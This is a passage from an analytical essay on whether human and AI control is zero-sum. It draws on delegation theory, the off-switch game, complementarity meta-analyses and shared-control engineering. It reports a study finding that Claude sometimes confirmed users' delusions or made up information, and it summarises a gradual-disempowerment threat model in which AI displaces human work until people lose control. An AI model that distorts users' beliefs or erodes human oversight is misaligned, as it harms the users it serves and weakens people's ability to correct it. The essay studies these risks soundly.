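For the harmful losses, Buijsman and colleagues propose changes to how people work with AI. They want systems to warn users about unusual inputs and professionals to practise regularly without AI. They also think people should have tasks of their own, because a person whose main job is to correct an AI system gets little practice and finds it hard to stay alert. In one breast-screening study they describe, a radiologist and an AI system read the same mammograms independently, and further tests followed if either flagged a concern. The radiologist still did the whole job, so she got as much practice as before. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge there is still no good evidence on whether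 warnings about unusual inputs would work.

None of this requires much system autonomy, since a person still makes the decision in most of their cases. So Prunkl can accept it and still deny an inherent trade-off. But much depends on her choice of example. Choosing groceries takes little skill, and Sarah doesn't seem to care much about it. If she were a chef and John chose her ingredients every day, she might lose her own judgment about food while remaining free in everything else. Buijsman and colleagues would call this a loss of autonomy. Dworkin would look at her life as a whole and might disagree. If she spent most of her waking hours in the kitchen, though, the two views would probably lead to the same conclusion.

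### What people hand over to Claude

Examples like Sarah's can't show how often people delegate in ways that harm their autonomy. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

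They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Like Prunkl, they don't count deference as a loss in itself. They also don't count the loss of some skills, such as navigating by the stars for someone who has GPS.

Voluntary delegation can still go wrong. In one of their examples, someone wants to protect a forest that developers plan to clear but has little time, so she asks an AI system to draft her public comment. The draft doesn't reflect her views. Unlike John's groceries, which Sarah can leave uneaten, the comment counts as the sender's opinion once she submits it.

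To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, over 95% of its grades were within one level of human grades. This is a lenient test, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be more than one level off only for severe cases.

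The table shows how common each kind of disempowerment potential was. The mild and moderate rates are approximate and come from a chart in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What might be distorted | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
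| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The category of actions is closest to delegation and includes, for example, users who had Claude write messages to a romantic partner and appeared to send them word for word. It was the most common category at the mild and moderate levels and the rarest at the severe level. People seem to hand over single personal decisions fairly often but seldom most of their decisions. Rates also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (Anthropic's chart shows about 9.5%), compared with under 1% of those about software development.

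These rates measure potential disempowerment, not actual harm. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they usually couldn't know what a user valued or what she did next. They compare this potential to that created by a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how he understands his illness. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers his own best interest. A user who regularly has Claude write her difficult messages could count as a moderate case even if every message said exactly what she meant.

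Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%, or about 270. Some of the users in this second group had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgments.

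The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell Claude. But grading errors could also make the figures too high. A grader that wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000 would produce about 300 false cases, more than the total for actions. People also regret messages they wrote themselves or sent on a friend's advice, and without a comparison group, the study can't show that using Claude made regret more likely.

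Most of the users had asked Claude to tell them what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. By Prunkl's standard, then, their delegation was voluntary, but it may not always have been informed. A user who asks whether her partner is manipulative may not realise how unreliable Claude's confident answer is when Claude has heard only her side.

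The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated, and those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

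A positive rating shows that a user was pleased at the time, which is weak evidence that she acted autonomously. Prunkl recommends a stricter test, based on the philosopher John Christman's work, of whether users still endorse their decisions after a chance to reflect on them critically. Applying this test would mean asking users, and Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews for future research.

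## When does more machine control mean less human control?

More machine control means less human control when only one of them can have it, as with the final say on a decision. Sarah lost the final say on what went into the basket when she asked John to choose her groceries. She hardly cared, but in other cases people care a great deal.

### One decision, one final say

If the loan officer can overrule the bank's AI system on the bakery loan, the system can't overrule him, however much either of them improves.

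The bank could try to share the final say by lending only when both the human and the AI system approve. Either could then block a loan, so whenever they disagreed, the side that refused would decide the outcome. A compromise, such as lending half the amount, would match neither side's decision.

This trade-off is real but can be small, because the final say matters only when the officer and the system disagree. If they agree on 95 of 100 applications, giving the system the final say changes at most five outcomes. However, disagreements can become rarer for a bad reason, since an officer who reads the score before forming his own opinion will probably agree with it more often.

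Limited time creates a similar trade-off. An officer with 20 hours a week for small loans can spend ten minutes on each of 120 applications. If the bank's software brings in 600 applications, he has two minutes for each, though he still signs every one. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2017) considers what happens if people's judgment gets worse as they monitor more situations. In his analysis, a person oversees some situations and leaves the rest to the machine. Another paper with the same main title shows that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve those decisions.

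Influence can also depend on rank. *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (Read, 2012), a review of theories of power, cites the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who held that one state's gain in power is always another's loss. Two states can both grow richer, but they can't both move ahead of each other. The same is true of any position that only one can hold. If a finance minister has time for only one briefing before a meeting, she can hear from her chief economist or read the AI system's summary. Only the one she chooses will influence her that morning, though both may draw on better information than they did last year.

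### Formal and real authority

A person can keep the right to decide and still lose control of the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority." Shareholders, for example, have limited control over their board of directors. Top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects from the company's divisions.

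Aghion and Tirole explain the gap between formal and real authority by who has the information. In their model, a principal and an agent can choose one of several projects or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and some are so bad that doing nothing is better than picking one blindly. If the principal's own investigation succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent's investigation succeeds, he proposes his own favourite, and she accepts it because she would probably do worse by choosing something else. He then has real authority over that decision, even though she still has formal authority.

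Anything that makes it harder for the principal to inform herself, such as too much work or an urgent decision, therefore gives the agent more real authority. Aghion and Tirole note that outside examiners who first get involved once a thesis is finished usually have to accept it. The agent's added authority doesn't always hurt the principal, because an agent who expects her to interfere less has more reason to look for good projects.

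The loan officer with two minutes per application is like the uninformed principal. He is allowed to overrule any score but has no time to find out which scores are wrong. The system has real authority over most of his decisions, although it has no preferences of its own. Any preferences its scores reflect are those of the managers and the vendor, who chose its objective.

Letting an AI system act first and correcting it later preserves only part of a person's control. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The agent needs no prior approval, and the principal can stop the agent afterwards at a cost, so the principal steps in only when the mistake is worse than the cost of fixing it. For example, if reversing a loan costs a bank £2,000 in fees, the bank will leave any mistake that would lose it less than that uncorrected.

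### When people stop trying

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this model to AI. An employer chooses whether an employee or an AI system makes the final decision. The system finds the employer's preferred option with a fixed probability and at no extra cost, while the employee has to make an effort to find a good one. The more reliable the system is, the less the employee's effort matters, so he tries less hard. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". The temptation is stronger when the system makes the final decision, because the employee's findings then count only if the system has found nothing.

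The table applies their formulas to a loan officer who has to find a suitable loan for each applicant. The bank's payoff is 1 for the loan it likes best, 0.9 for the loan the officer likes best, and 0 for no loan. (The numbers are invented. They assume that the bank's favourite loan is worth half as much to the officer as his own, and that each further improvement in his success rate takes more effort than the last.)

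| How often the AI finds a suitable loan | Who decides | How often the officer finds one | Bank's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Officer | 80% | 0.72 |
| 40% | Officer | 64% | 0.72 |
| 40% | AI | 48% | 0.66 |
| 90% | Officer | 44% | 0.90 |
| 90% | AI | 8% | 0.91 |

If the bank gives the final decision to an AI system that succeeds 40% of the time, it does worse than it would with no AI. The system chooses the loan in 40% of cases, and the officer chooses in 29%, which is 48% of the remaining cases. In the other 31%, neither finds a suitable loan. Without AI, the officer chose in 80% of cases. The system has gained 40 percentage points and the officer has lost 51, so giving a machine more control can make people lose more control than the machine gains.

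The officer also finds fewer loans himself when he keeps the final decision, though his formal authority is unchanged. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may sometimes do best to leave the decision with the employee, or even to choose a less reliable system than it could have. Sometimes the employer gains from a system biased against the employee's interests, because the employee will work harder to avoid its recommendations.

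That would be a strange way to run a bank, and managers can motivate people in other ways, such as bonuses, which the model leaves out. The paper also has no data on how much effort employees withdraw. Only the employee's control is at stake. In every row of the table, the bank's managers can return the final decision to the employee.

### What a veto is worth

Human control is valuable when a person can tell which of a machine's actions to stop. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow or forbid it. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

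Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts without asking, the average result is

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2.$$

If she always knows whether an action is good or bad, she allows the good ones and stops the bad ones. The average is then 0.6 × 10 = 6, so her veto is worth 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that giving a fully rational human the final say never makes such a robot do worse at its own objective. The robot does strictly better if it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad for her.

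The result depends on the robot having no aims of its own. If a vendor has tuned a lending system to lend too much, the system does worse by the vendor's standard each time an officer stops an oversized loan, so human control costs the vendor money.

The veto is also useless if the person doesn't look at what she approves. If she approves a fixed share of proposals at random, she gets an average between 0, for never acting, and 2, for always acting. With 97% approval she gets 1.94, slightly less than the 2 she would get with no review.

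Most reviewers do look but sometimes get it wrong. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. She then allows a share $1-e$ of the good actions and a share $e$ of the bad ones, so the average is

$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e.$$

This is better than the unchecked result of 2 only if $e$ is below 0.4, the fraction of the robot's proposals that are bad. When good and bad actions have equal stakes, a reviewer helps only if she is wrong less often than the machine. Someone who errs 10% of the time improves a system that is wrong 40% of the time but worsens one that is wrong 5% of the time.

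The comparison changes if a bad action does much more harm than a good one does good. Suppose a good action gains 10, a bad one loses 200, and the system is wrong only 5% of the time. Acting unchecked then gives −0.5 on average, and adding a reviewer who errs 10% of the time raises this to 7.55. The reviewer helps even though she is wrong twice as often as the system, because blocking a good action only gives up a gain of 10, while blocking a bad one prevents a loss of 200.

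Human error rates may also vary with the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mainly when little is at stake. By their formula, someone who errs 10% of the time when the stakes are 10 would err about 1% of the time when the stakes are 20. A tired reviewer may not follow this pattern, since a disastrous request can look as ordinary as the ones before it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the robot should do for any pattern of human error. In some cases the robot clearly shouldn't ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

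Waiting for a person can be costly too. If the delay costs $d$, review is worthwhile in the first example only when

$$6 - 10e - d > 2, \quad \text{or} \quad d < 4 - 10e.$$

Waiting for a reviewer who errs 10% of the time is worthwhile if the loss from the delay is less than 3. If the loss is more than 4, waiting isn't worthwhile even for a perfect reviewer. This is why a loan to a bakery can usually wait for approval, while an airbag has to deploy without it.

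Human control improves results when a person can catch harmful mistakes in time, but worsens them when the person's own errors or the added delay do more damage than the caught mistakes would have. People may still want control in those cases because they care who makes the decision.

### Is power a fixed sum?

Sociologists had a similar dispute about power long before modern AI. In *The Power Elite* (1956), C. Wright Mills argued that a small, privileged group held a growing share of the power in American society. Talcott Parsons objected that Mills treated power as zero-sum, as if one group could get what it wanted only by stopping another from doing so. The assumption is very old; Read cites research on ancient Javanese culture, in which people believed that the universe contained a constant amount of power.

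In *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963), Parsons offered an alternative to the zero-sum model by comparing power to bank credit. A bank lends out its customers' savings, firms invest the money, and the economy can grow. Similarly, citizens who trust a government commit to obeying its laws, which allows it to do things that nobody could do before. His main example was the New Deal, the expansion of the US government's role in the economy in the 1930s. Power can also shrink when trust collapses, as credit does in a bank run, and Parsons thought the anti-communist accusations of the McCarthy era had this effect. He thought the total amount of power was fixed only in the special case where politics becomes purely routine.

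Parsons's argument shows how the total amount of power could grow, but not who gets the increase. Read compares him to an economist who can track national income but can't say anything useful about the median household. Even if Parsons was right that power has no fixed total, Mills could still be right that an elite was gaining power at everyone else's expense. *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968) calls Parsons's account at least as partisan as the view he wanted to replace.

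The total power of a society can grow while most of its members lose control over their lives, as the first states illustrate. The sociologist Michael Mann used Parsons's idea to explain how these states emerged around 3000 BC in places such as Mesopotamia and Egypt. Their rulers could organise work and war on a new scale, but Mann thinks most people lost out because they could no longer leave.

The psychologist Tannenbaum (1962), in *Control in Organizations*, used surveys to examine whether one group's gain in control is another's loss. Researchers asked employees to rate how much say each level of their organisation had, usually on a five-point scale, and plotted the answers as a curve, now called a control graph. Among 31 departments of one company that did essentially the same work, workers, supervisors and managers all had more influence in the most productive third than in the least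 productive third. If control were a fixed amount, more influence for workers would have meant less for someone else.

Tannenbaum reports a comparison by F. C. Mann and L. R. Hoffman of an older power plant and a new, highly automated one. The table gives the workers' average ratings, from 1 (hardly any say) to 5 (a great deal).

| Group | Older plant | Automated plant |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2.64 | 3.12 |
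| Foremen | 2.42 | 3.51 |
| Front office | 4.56 | 4.48 |

Workers and foremen both had significantly more say in the automated plant, and the front office had about as much as before. This counts against the idea that machines always take control from the people who work with them. But the evidence comes from only two plants, and the ratings record what workers believed. The new plant also employed fewer people, and a control graph leaves out anyone whose job has disappeared. More total control isn't always linked to better performance, since a study of thirty car dealerships found no such link.

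These results are consistent with the point about the final say. A foreman who listens to his crew still sets the shift rota, but their suggestions change what he decides, and they may cooperate more readily in return. The foreman and crew both gain influence over each other across many decisions, though one side still prevails in any particular dispute.

That kind of growth requires influence in both directions, which many AI systems don't allow. If the bank's system keeps producing the same scores whatever the officer tells it, he can't influence it the way the crew influenced the foreman. But if its developers regularly use his corrections to improve it, his judgment can affect thousands of loans he never sees, and he could gain influence over how the bank lends even as the system gains control over individual loans.

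### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose much of their control through many delegations that are each reasonable. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that whole societies could lose control this way as AI systems slowly take over human work. They think this could happen without a sudden leap in AI abilities or any openly hostile system, and could end in an existential catastrophe.

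The argument starts from the fact that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, each institution has a reason to use it, and those that refuse may fall behind their competitors. As institutions need people less, people lose bargaining power. A strike has little force if the company can run without its staff, and voters have less influence if their representatives can't understand or question the systems that run the government. These losses can reinforce each other, for example when companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to lobby against laws that would protect them.

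*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one route in more detail, in which AI spreads through the economy and displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. Many systems contribute to this outcome, and nobody needs to intend it. The paper concludes that much of the effort to manage the risk would have to focus on how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met.

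Individually reasonable choices to delegate could add up to a bad result. Suppose ten towns can each delegate their planning decisions to the same AI vendor. Each town that delegates saves 3 units of money, but it also dismisses planners whom all ten towns relied on to check the vendor's work, which costs every town 0.5, including itself. Each town therefore gains 2.5 by delegating, whatever the others do. But if all ten delegate, each saves 3 and loses 5, so each ends up 2 worse off. No town can solve this by withdrawing its consent, because leaving alone would make it poorer still. These numbers are invented, and if the shared cost were small enough, delegation would benefit everyone.

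Critics question whether the process would go on long enough to do this much damage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh both assume that technology keeps progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. But the disruption could itself interrupt that progress. Mass unemployment might leave companies with too few customers to pay for more AI, or lead voters to demand limits while they still had the power to impose them.

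Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence without any single transformative advance. Institutions could continue to adopt existing systems for years after progress slowed. But the argument would fail if progress stopped early and permanently, before AI could replace most human work, because institutions would still need people, and people would keep much of their bargaining power.

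Another objection is that the people who own the AI systems would still be in control. Some people would then gain power over others, as Mills feared, but humanity as a whole would not lose power. A defender of the argument can reply that competition limits owners too, because an owner who overrules her company's AI system to protect local jobs may lose business to one who doesn't. This reply is weaker where owners face little competition or where a law binds them all equally.

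Kulveit and colleagues do not think the outcome is inevitable. They call for regulation, international coordination and more research, and want to strengthen human influence as well as limit AI's influence. The hardest question is whether people could keep their political rights once institutions no longer needed their work. History gives little guidance, because the governments that extended the vote to most adults also depended on those adults as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

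## Does sharing a decision beat giving it to one side?

Institutions have a reason to keep people involved in a decision if a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. Researchers call this complementarity, or synergy. It occurs in some experiments but is not typical. On average, people working with AI have done better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was stronger alone.

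### When the pair beats the system

Suppose a hypothetical loan officer predicts repayment correctly for 80% of borrowers, and the bank's AI system does so for 90%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the officer is no more likely to be wrong about a borrower when the system is. Both are then right about 72% of borrowers (0.8 × 0.9) and both wrong about 2%. They disagree about the other 26%. Since the answer is yes or no, one of them must be right in each of these cases. The system is right about 18% of all borrowers this way, and the officer about 8%.

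If the bank assigns cases at random, half to each, it gets 85% right, the average of the two. If somebody could always choose correctly between them, it would get 98% right. In practice, the officer often sees both answers and settles the disagreements himself. If he settles them correctly with probability $p$, the pair's accuracy is

$$0.72 + 0.26p.$$

| What the officer does when they disagree | $p$ | Pair's accuracy |
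|---|---|---|
| Always picks the wrong answer | 0 | 72% |
| Always keeps his own answer | 0.31 | 80% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 85% |
| Always accepts the system's answer | 0.69 | 90% |
| Always picks the right answer | 1 | 98% |

The pair beats the system only if $p$ is above about 0.69. The officer can reach 0.69 by accepting all of the system's answers, so to do better he must reject some of them and mostly be right when he does. If $p$ is below 0.31, the pair does worse than he would alone. This could happen if he trusted himself most in the cases he got wrong.

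Knowing that the system is usually more accurate doesn't help the officer beat it, because that only gives him a reason to accept all its answers. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a more general result by Peng and colleagues that complementarity is generally impossible if the rule for combining answers uses only each party's overall accuracy. The officer needs information about the particular case, such as a letter showing that the borrower has just lost her biggest customer.

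A better system also makes complementarity harder to achieve. If the system were right 95% of the time, the officer would have to settle 83% of disagreements correctly to improve on it, and at 99% he would have to settle 96% correctly. In clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which a large AI advantage can lead people to correct the AI less.

Assuming independent errors probably overstates the benefit of sharing the decision, since the officer and the system read much of the same file. If the officer were wrong in every case the system got wrong, even someone who always chose the better of their two answers would get only 90% of cases right.

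The 98% limit applies to choosing between two finished answers. On open-ended questions, a person and an AI system may work out an answer that neither would have found alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes evidence of this from a study by Riedl and Weidmann, in which people did better with AI help than alone, even on questions the AI could not solve by itself.

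### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare experiments that scored performance differently, it measured each effect with Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

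| Experiments | Pair compared with the better party alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The result for creating content comes from only 34 effect sizes and is compatible with no gain, though it is significantly better than the result for choosing among options.

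Whether the person or the AI was better at the task made a larger difference. In one set of experiments, people used the same interface for different tasks, with AI systems that were right 73% of the time. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If human and AI errors in the hotel task were independent, people settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly, but they needed to settle 69% correctly to match the AI's accuracy.

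People in these experiments may have had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants were told the right answers as they went along. A typical participant did 30 tasks in one session without practice. Results were somewhat better with this feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), but the evidence for a difference was tentative. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain this.

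### Newer models

Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern so far. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update that AI agents can rerun as new studies appear, combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measure of the AI working alone, so the second result is based on much less data. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced that loss to −0.20. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human checks on their work were small.

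A person can gain almost nothing from working with an AI model, even one that does the task better than they do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The results are better in some tasks. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes an experiment on managing stock in which people with a language model outperformed both people who had only conventional optimisation software and a fully automated system. The paper also warns that an average can show complementarity even when no individual achieves it. Suppose the AI scores 80, one planner scores 95 alone and another scores 55. If the strong planner ignores the AI and the weak one copies it, they score 95 and 80. Their average is 87.5, higher than the AI's 80 and their own earlier average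 of 75. But neither planner has beaten both the AI's score and her own earlier score. The company could have got the same result by letting the strong planner decide alone and giving the other planner's work to the AI.

The update also found better joint results when people and AI did different parts of a task. This was an exploratory comparison between studies, so it doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

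### Letting the system choose who answers

If people are bad at judging when to trust an AI system, developers can train the system to decide when to hand a case to a person, an approach called learning to defer. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with the version that takes human experts' decisions into account.

Developers start with past cases for which they have the right answer, the system's answer and a person's answer. They use these to train a rule that predicts who is more likely to be right about a new case. The system answers unless the person's expected advantage is large enough to justify asking her. Developers can add such a rule to a finished system, or train the rule and the system together so that the system concentrates on cases people find hard.

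Suppose the bank's system is right about 95% of routine loans, which make up four fifths of the total, and 70% of unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is still 90%. The officer is right about 80% of both kinds. If he takes the unusual loans and the system takes the rest, they get

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.92$$

of the cases right. If the bank gave him a random fifth of the loans instead, they would get 88% right. Either way, he and the system share the workload, but only one of them decides each case.

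In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind achieved complementarity with a simple rule of this kind. They had an AI system and online workers fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The system was right 87.7% of the time, and the workers' majority vote 80.6%. The researchers ran the system 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement between valid runs as its confidence. They then took the workers' verdict on the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower. On those sentences the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

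Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the workers could see search results and quotations that the system had found, but not its verdict. Showing them the verdict and the system's confidence made them rely too much on the system. The gains may be hard to maintain, because the evidence stopped helping as workers gained practice. The first gain may also be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers chose a confidence threshold that did best on these same sentences.

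The same approach barely helped on a wider range of questions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used GPT-5-mini for tasks such as answering science questions and detecting deception. Combining people with the model gave the right answer 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

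A later study found more room for improvement, but the researchers still couldn't achieve it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe, from tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so a rule that always chose the correct side when only one was right would reach 78.0%. To beat Sonnet, a rule needed to choose correctly in just over 55% of those cases. Across 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures, the best rules tested still averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better party alone.

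AI help can also make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When Sonnet suggested up to three answers, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions it had got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on those it had got right. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show that the help caused the changes. If it did, a bank might do better to have its officer judge an unusual loan before seeing the score.

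### Advisers, coaches and delegates

People may also prefer a way of sharing decisions that does not give them the best results. Zhu, Thain and colleagues studied this in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), using a bargaining game with 243 people in groups of three. Each player had coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, so a trade could benefit both sides. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two privately accepted or declined it.

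Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each. The Advisor recommended a move, which the player could change. The Coach commented on a move the player had already planned. The Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could decline the help on any turn.

The table shows which kind of help people said they would choose if they played again, and how much more their groups gained than earlier groups without AI. Those earlier groups gained 53.7% of the largest possible total.

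| Kind of help | Share of players who preferred it | Change in group gains, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 |
| None | 21% | – |

Only the Delegate seems to have made a substantial difference, and the evidence for that is weak. The result was statistically significant on its own (p = .033) but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = .10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign players to play with or without AI.

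Players who made all their own proposals in the Delegate games also seemed to benefit. They gained an average of 21.8% of the possible total each, compared with 20.1% for players who let the Delegate make proposals and 17.9% for players in the earlier groups. Their higher average may partly reflect skill, since better players may have chosen to make their own proposals, and the gain over the earlier groups was not significant after correction.

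The Advisor and Delegate games differed mainly in the offers people made without AI, which were more valuable in the Delegate games. It is not clear why. Players used the Advisor for 55% of their offers and the Delegate for 49%, and the accepted trades that came from those offers were about equally valuable. So the "human filter" that Zhu and colleagues propose, in which people ignored the AI's suggestions or made them more cautious, doesn't explain the Advisor's poor results well. Players did change 29% of the offers they had asked the Advisor for, more often making the trade smaller than larger. The Advisor also took about ten seconds of a 60-second turn, which left players less time to consider its suggestions.

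The preference for the Advisor may have been reasonable. The researchers deliberately didn't tell players how good the AI was, so players had reason to check its moves. Many people also like to be in control. Cautious, balanced trades may build trust between people who expect to deal with each other again, but a short game with strangers doesn't reward that.

### What poor joint results justify

If the loan officer can't tell which of the system's predictions to reject, the bank will get more accurate predictions by leaving them to the system. In the hotel-review experiment, giving people the final say lowered accuracy by four percentage points. By the same reasoning, a doctor who is more accurate than an AI system but often follows its bad advice should decide without it. But average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and a veto can still be worth keeping if it prevents a few very serious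 ones.

Poor joint performance does not show that agency is a fixed quantity. In the first loan example, the officer settles every disagreement whatever the value of $p$, yet the pair's accuracy can range from 72% to 98%. In the deferral example, he always decides a fifth of the cases, but accuracy is 92% if the bank chooses those cases well and 88% if it chooses them at random. The same division of decisions can produce good or bad results, so a bad result isn't evidence that the machine gained agency at the officer's expense.

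Good joint performance doesn't by itself refute the zero-sum model, because being more accurate isn't the same as having more agency. A defender of the model can say that a loan officer and an AI system have the same total agency as before and merely use it better. This reply is less convincing if agency is a capacity to affect what happens. Suppose the officer wants to lend to people who will repay, and evidence from the system helps him do so more often while he still makes every decision. He seems to have gained some of that capacity without taking any decisions from the system.

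The bargaining game raises a similar problem for the zero-sum model. Players who made all their own proposals still seem to have gained from playing in games where others could use the Delegate. If that gain is real, counting who made each proposal wouldn't show it.

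## Do the human and machine shares of an outcome add up to a fixed total?

The human and machine shares of an outcome add up to a fixed total under some ways of measuring them but not others. Engineers who combine a person's steering with a machine's usually give the two inputs weights that add up to one. Measures of how much each party contributed to a result often have no fixed total, and the two shares can add up to twice the outcome or to zero.

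### Steering by weighted average

Some powered wheelchairs have software that plans its own path while the user steers with a joystick. The chair has one set of motors, so it needs a way to turn two inputs into one command. A common method is a weighted average, which engineers call linear blending:

$$\text{command} = \alpha \times \text{human input} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{machine input}$$

Blending applies the zero-sum model as a formula, giving the person a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and the machine a weight of $1 - \alpha$. According to *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025), blending has become the dominant approach to shared control because it is more flexible than switching control back and forth.

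Suppose there is a pillar straight ahead, and write −1 for steering fully left and +1 for fully right. The person steers left and the machine steers right. Either would miss the pillar, but with equal weights the command is

$$0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 1 = 0,$$

and the chair hits it.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If the chair needs a command of at least 0.4 in either direction to miss the pillar, $\alpha$ must be at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. The chair goes right at 0.3, overriding the person's safe choice, and left at 0.7, with the machine only pulling against the person. Trautman (2015) describes this dilemma in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* and proves that when the person or the machine has more than one likely plan, blending is in general not the best compromise between safety, efficiency and agreement with the person. He accepts that it is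 when each side has a single likely plan, as on an empty road with one gentle bend.

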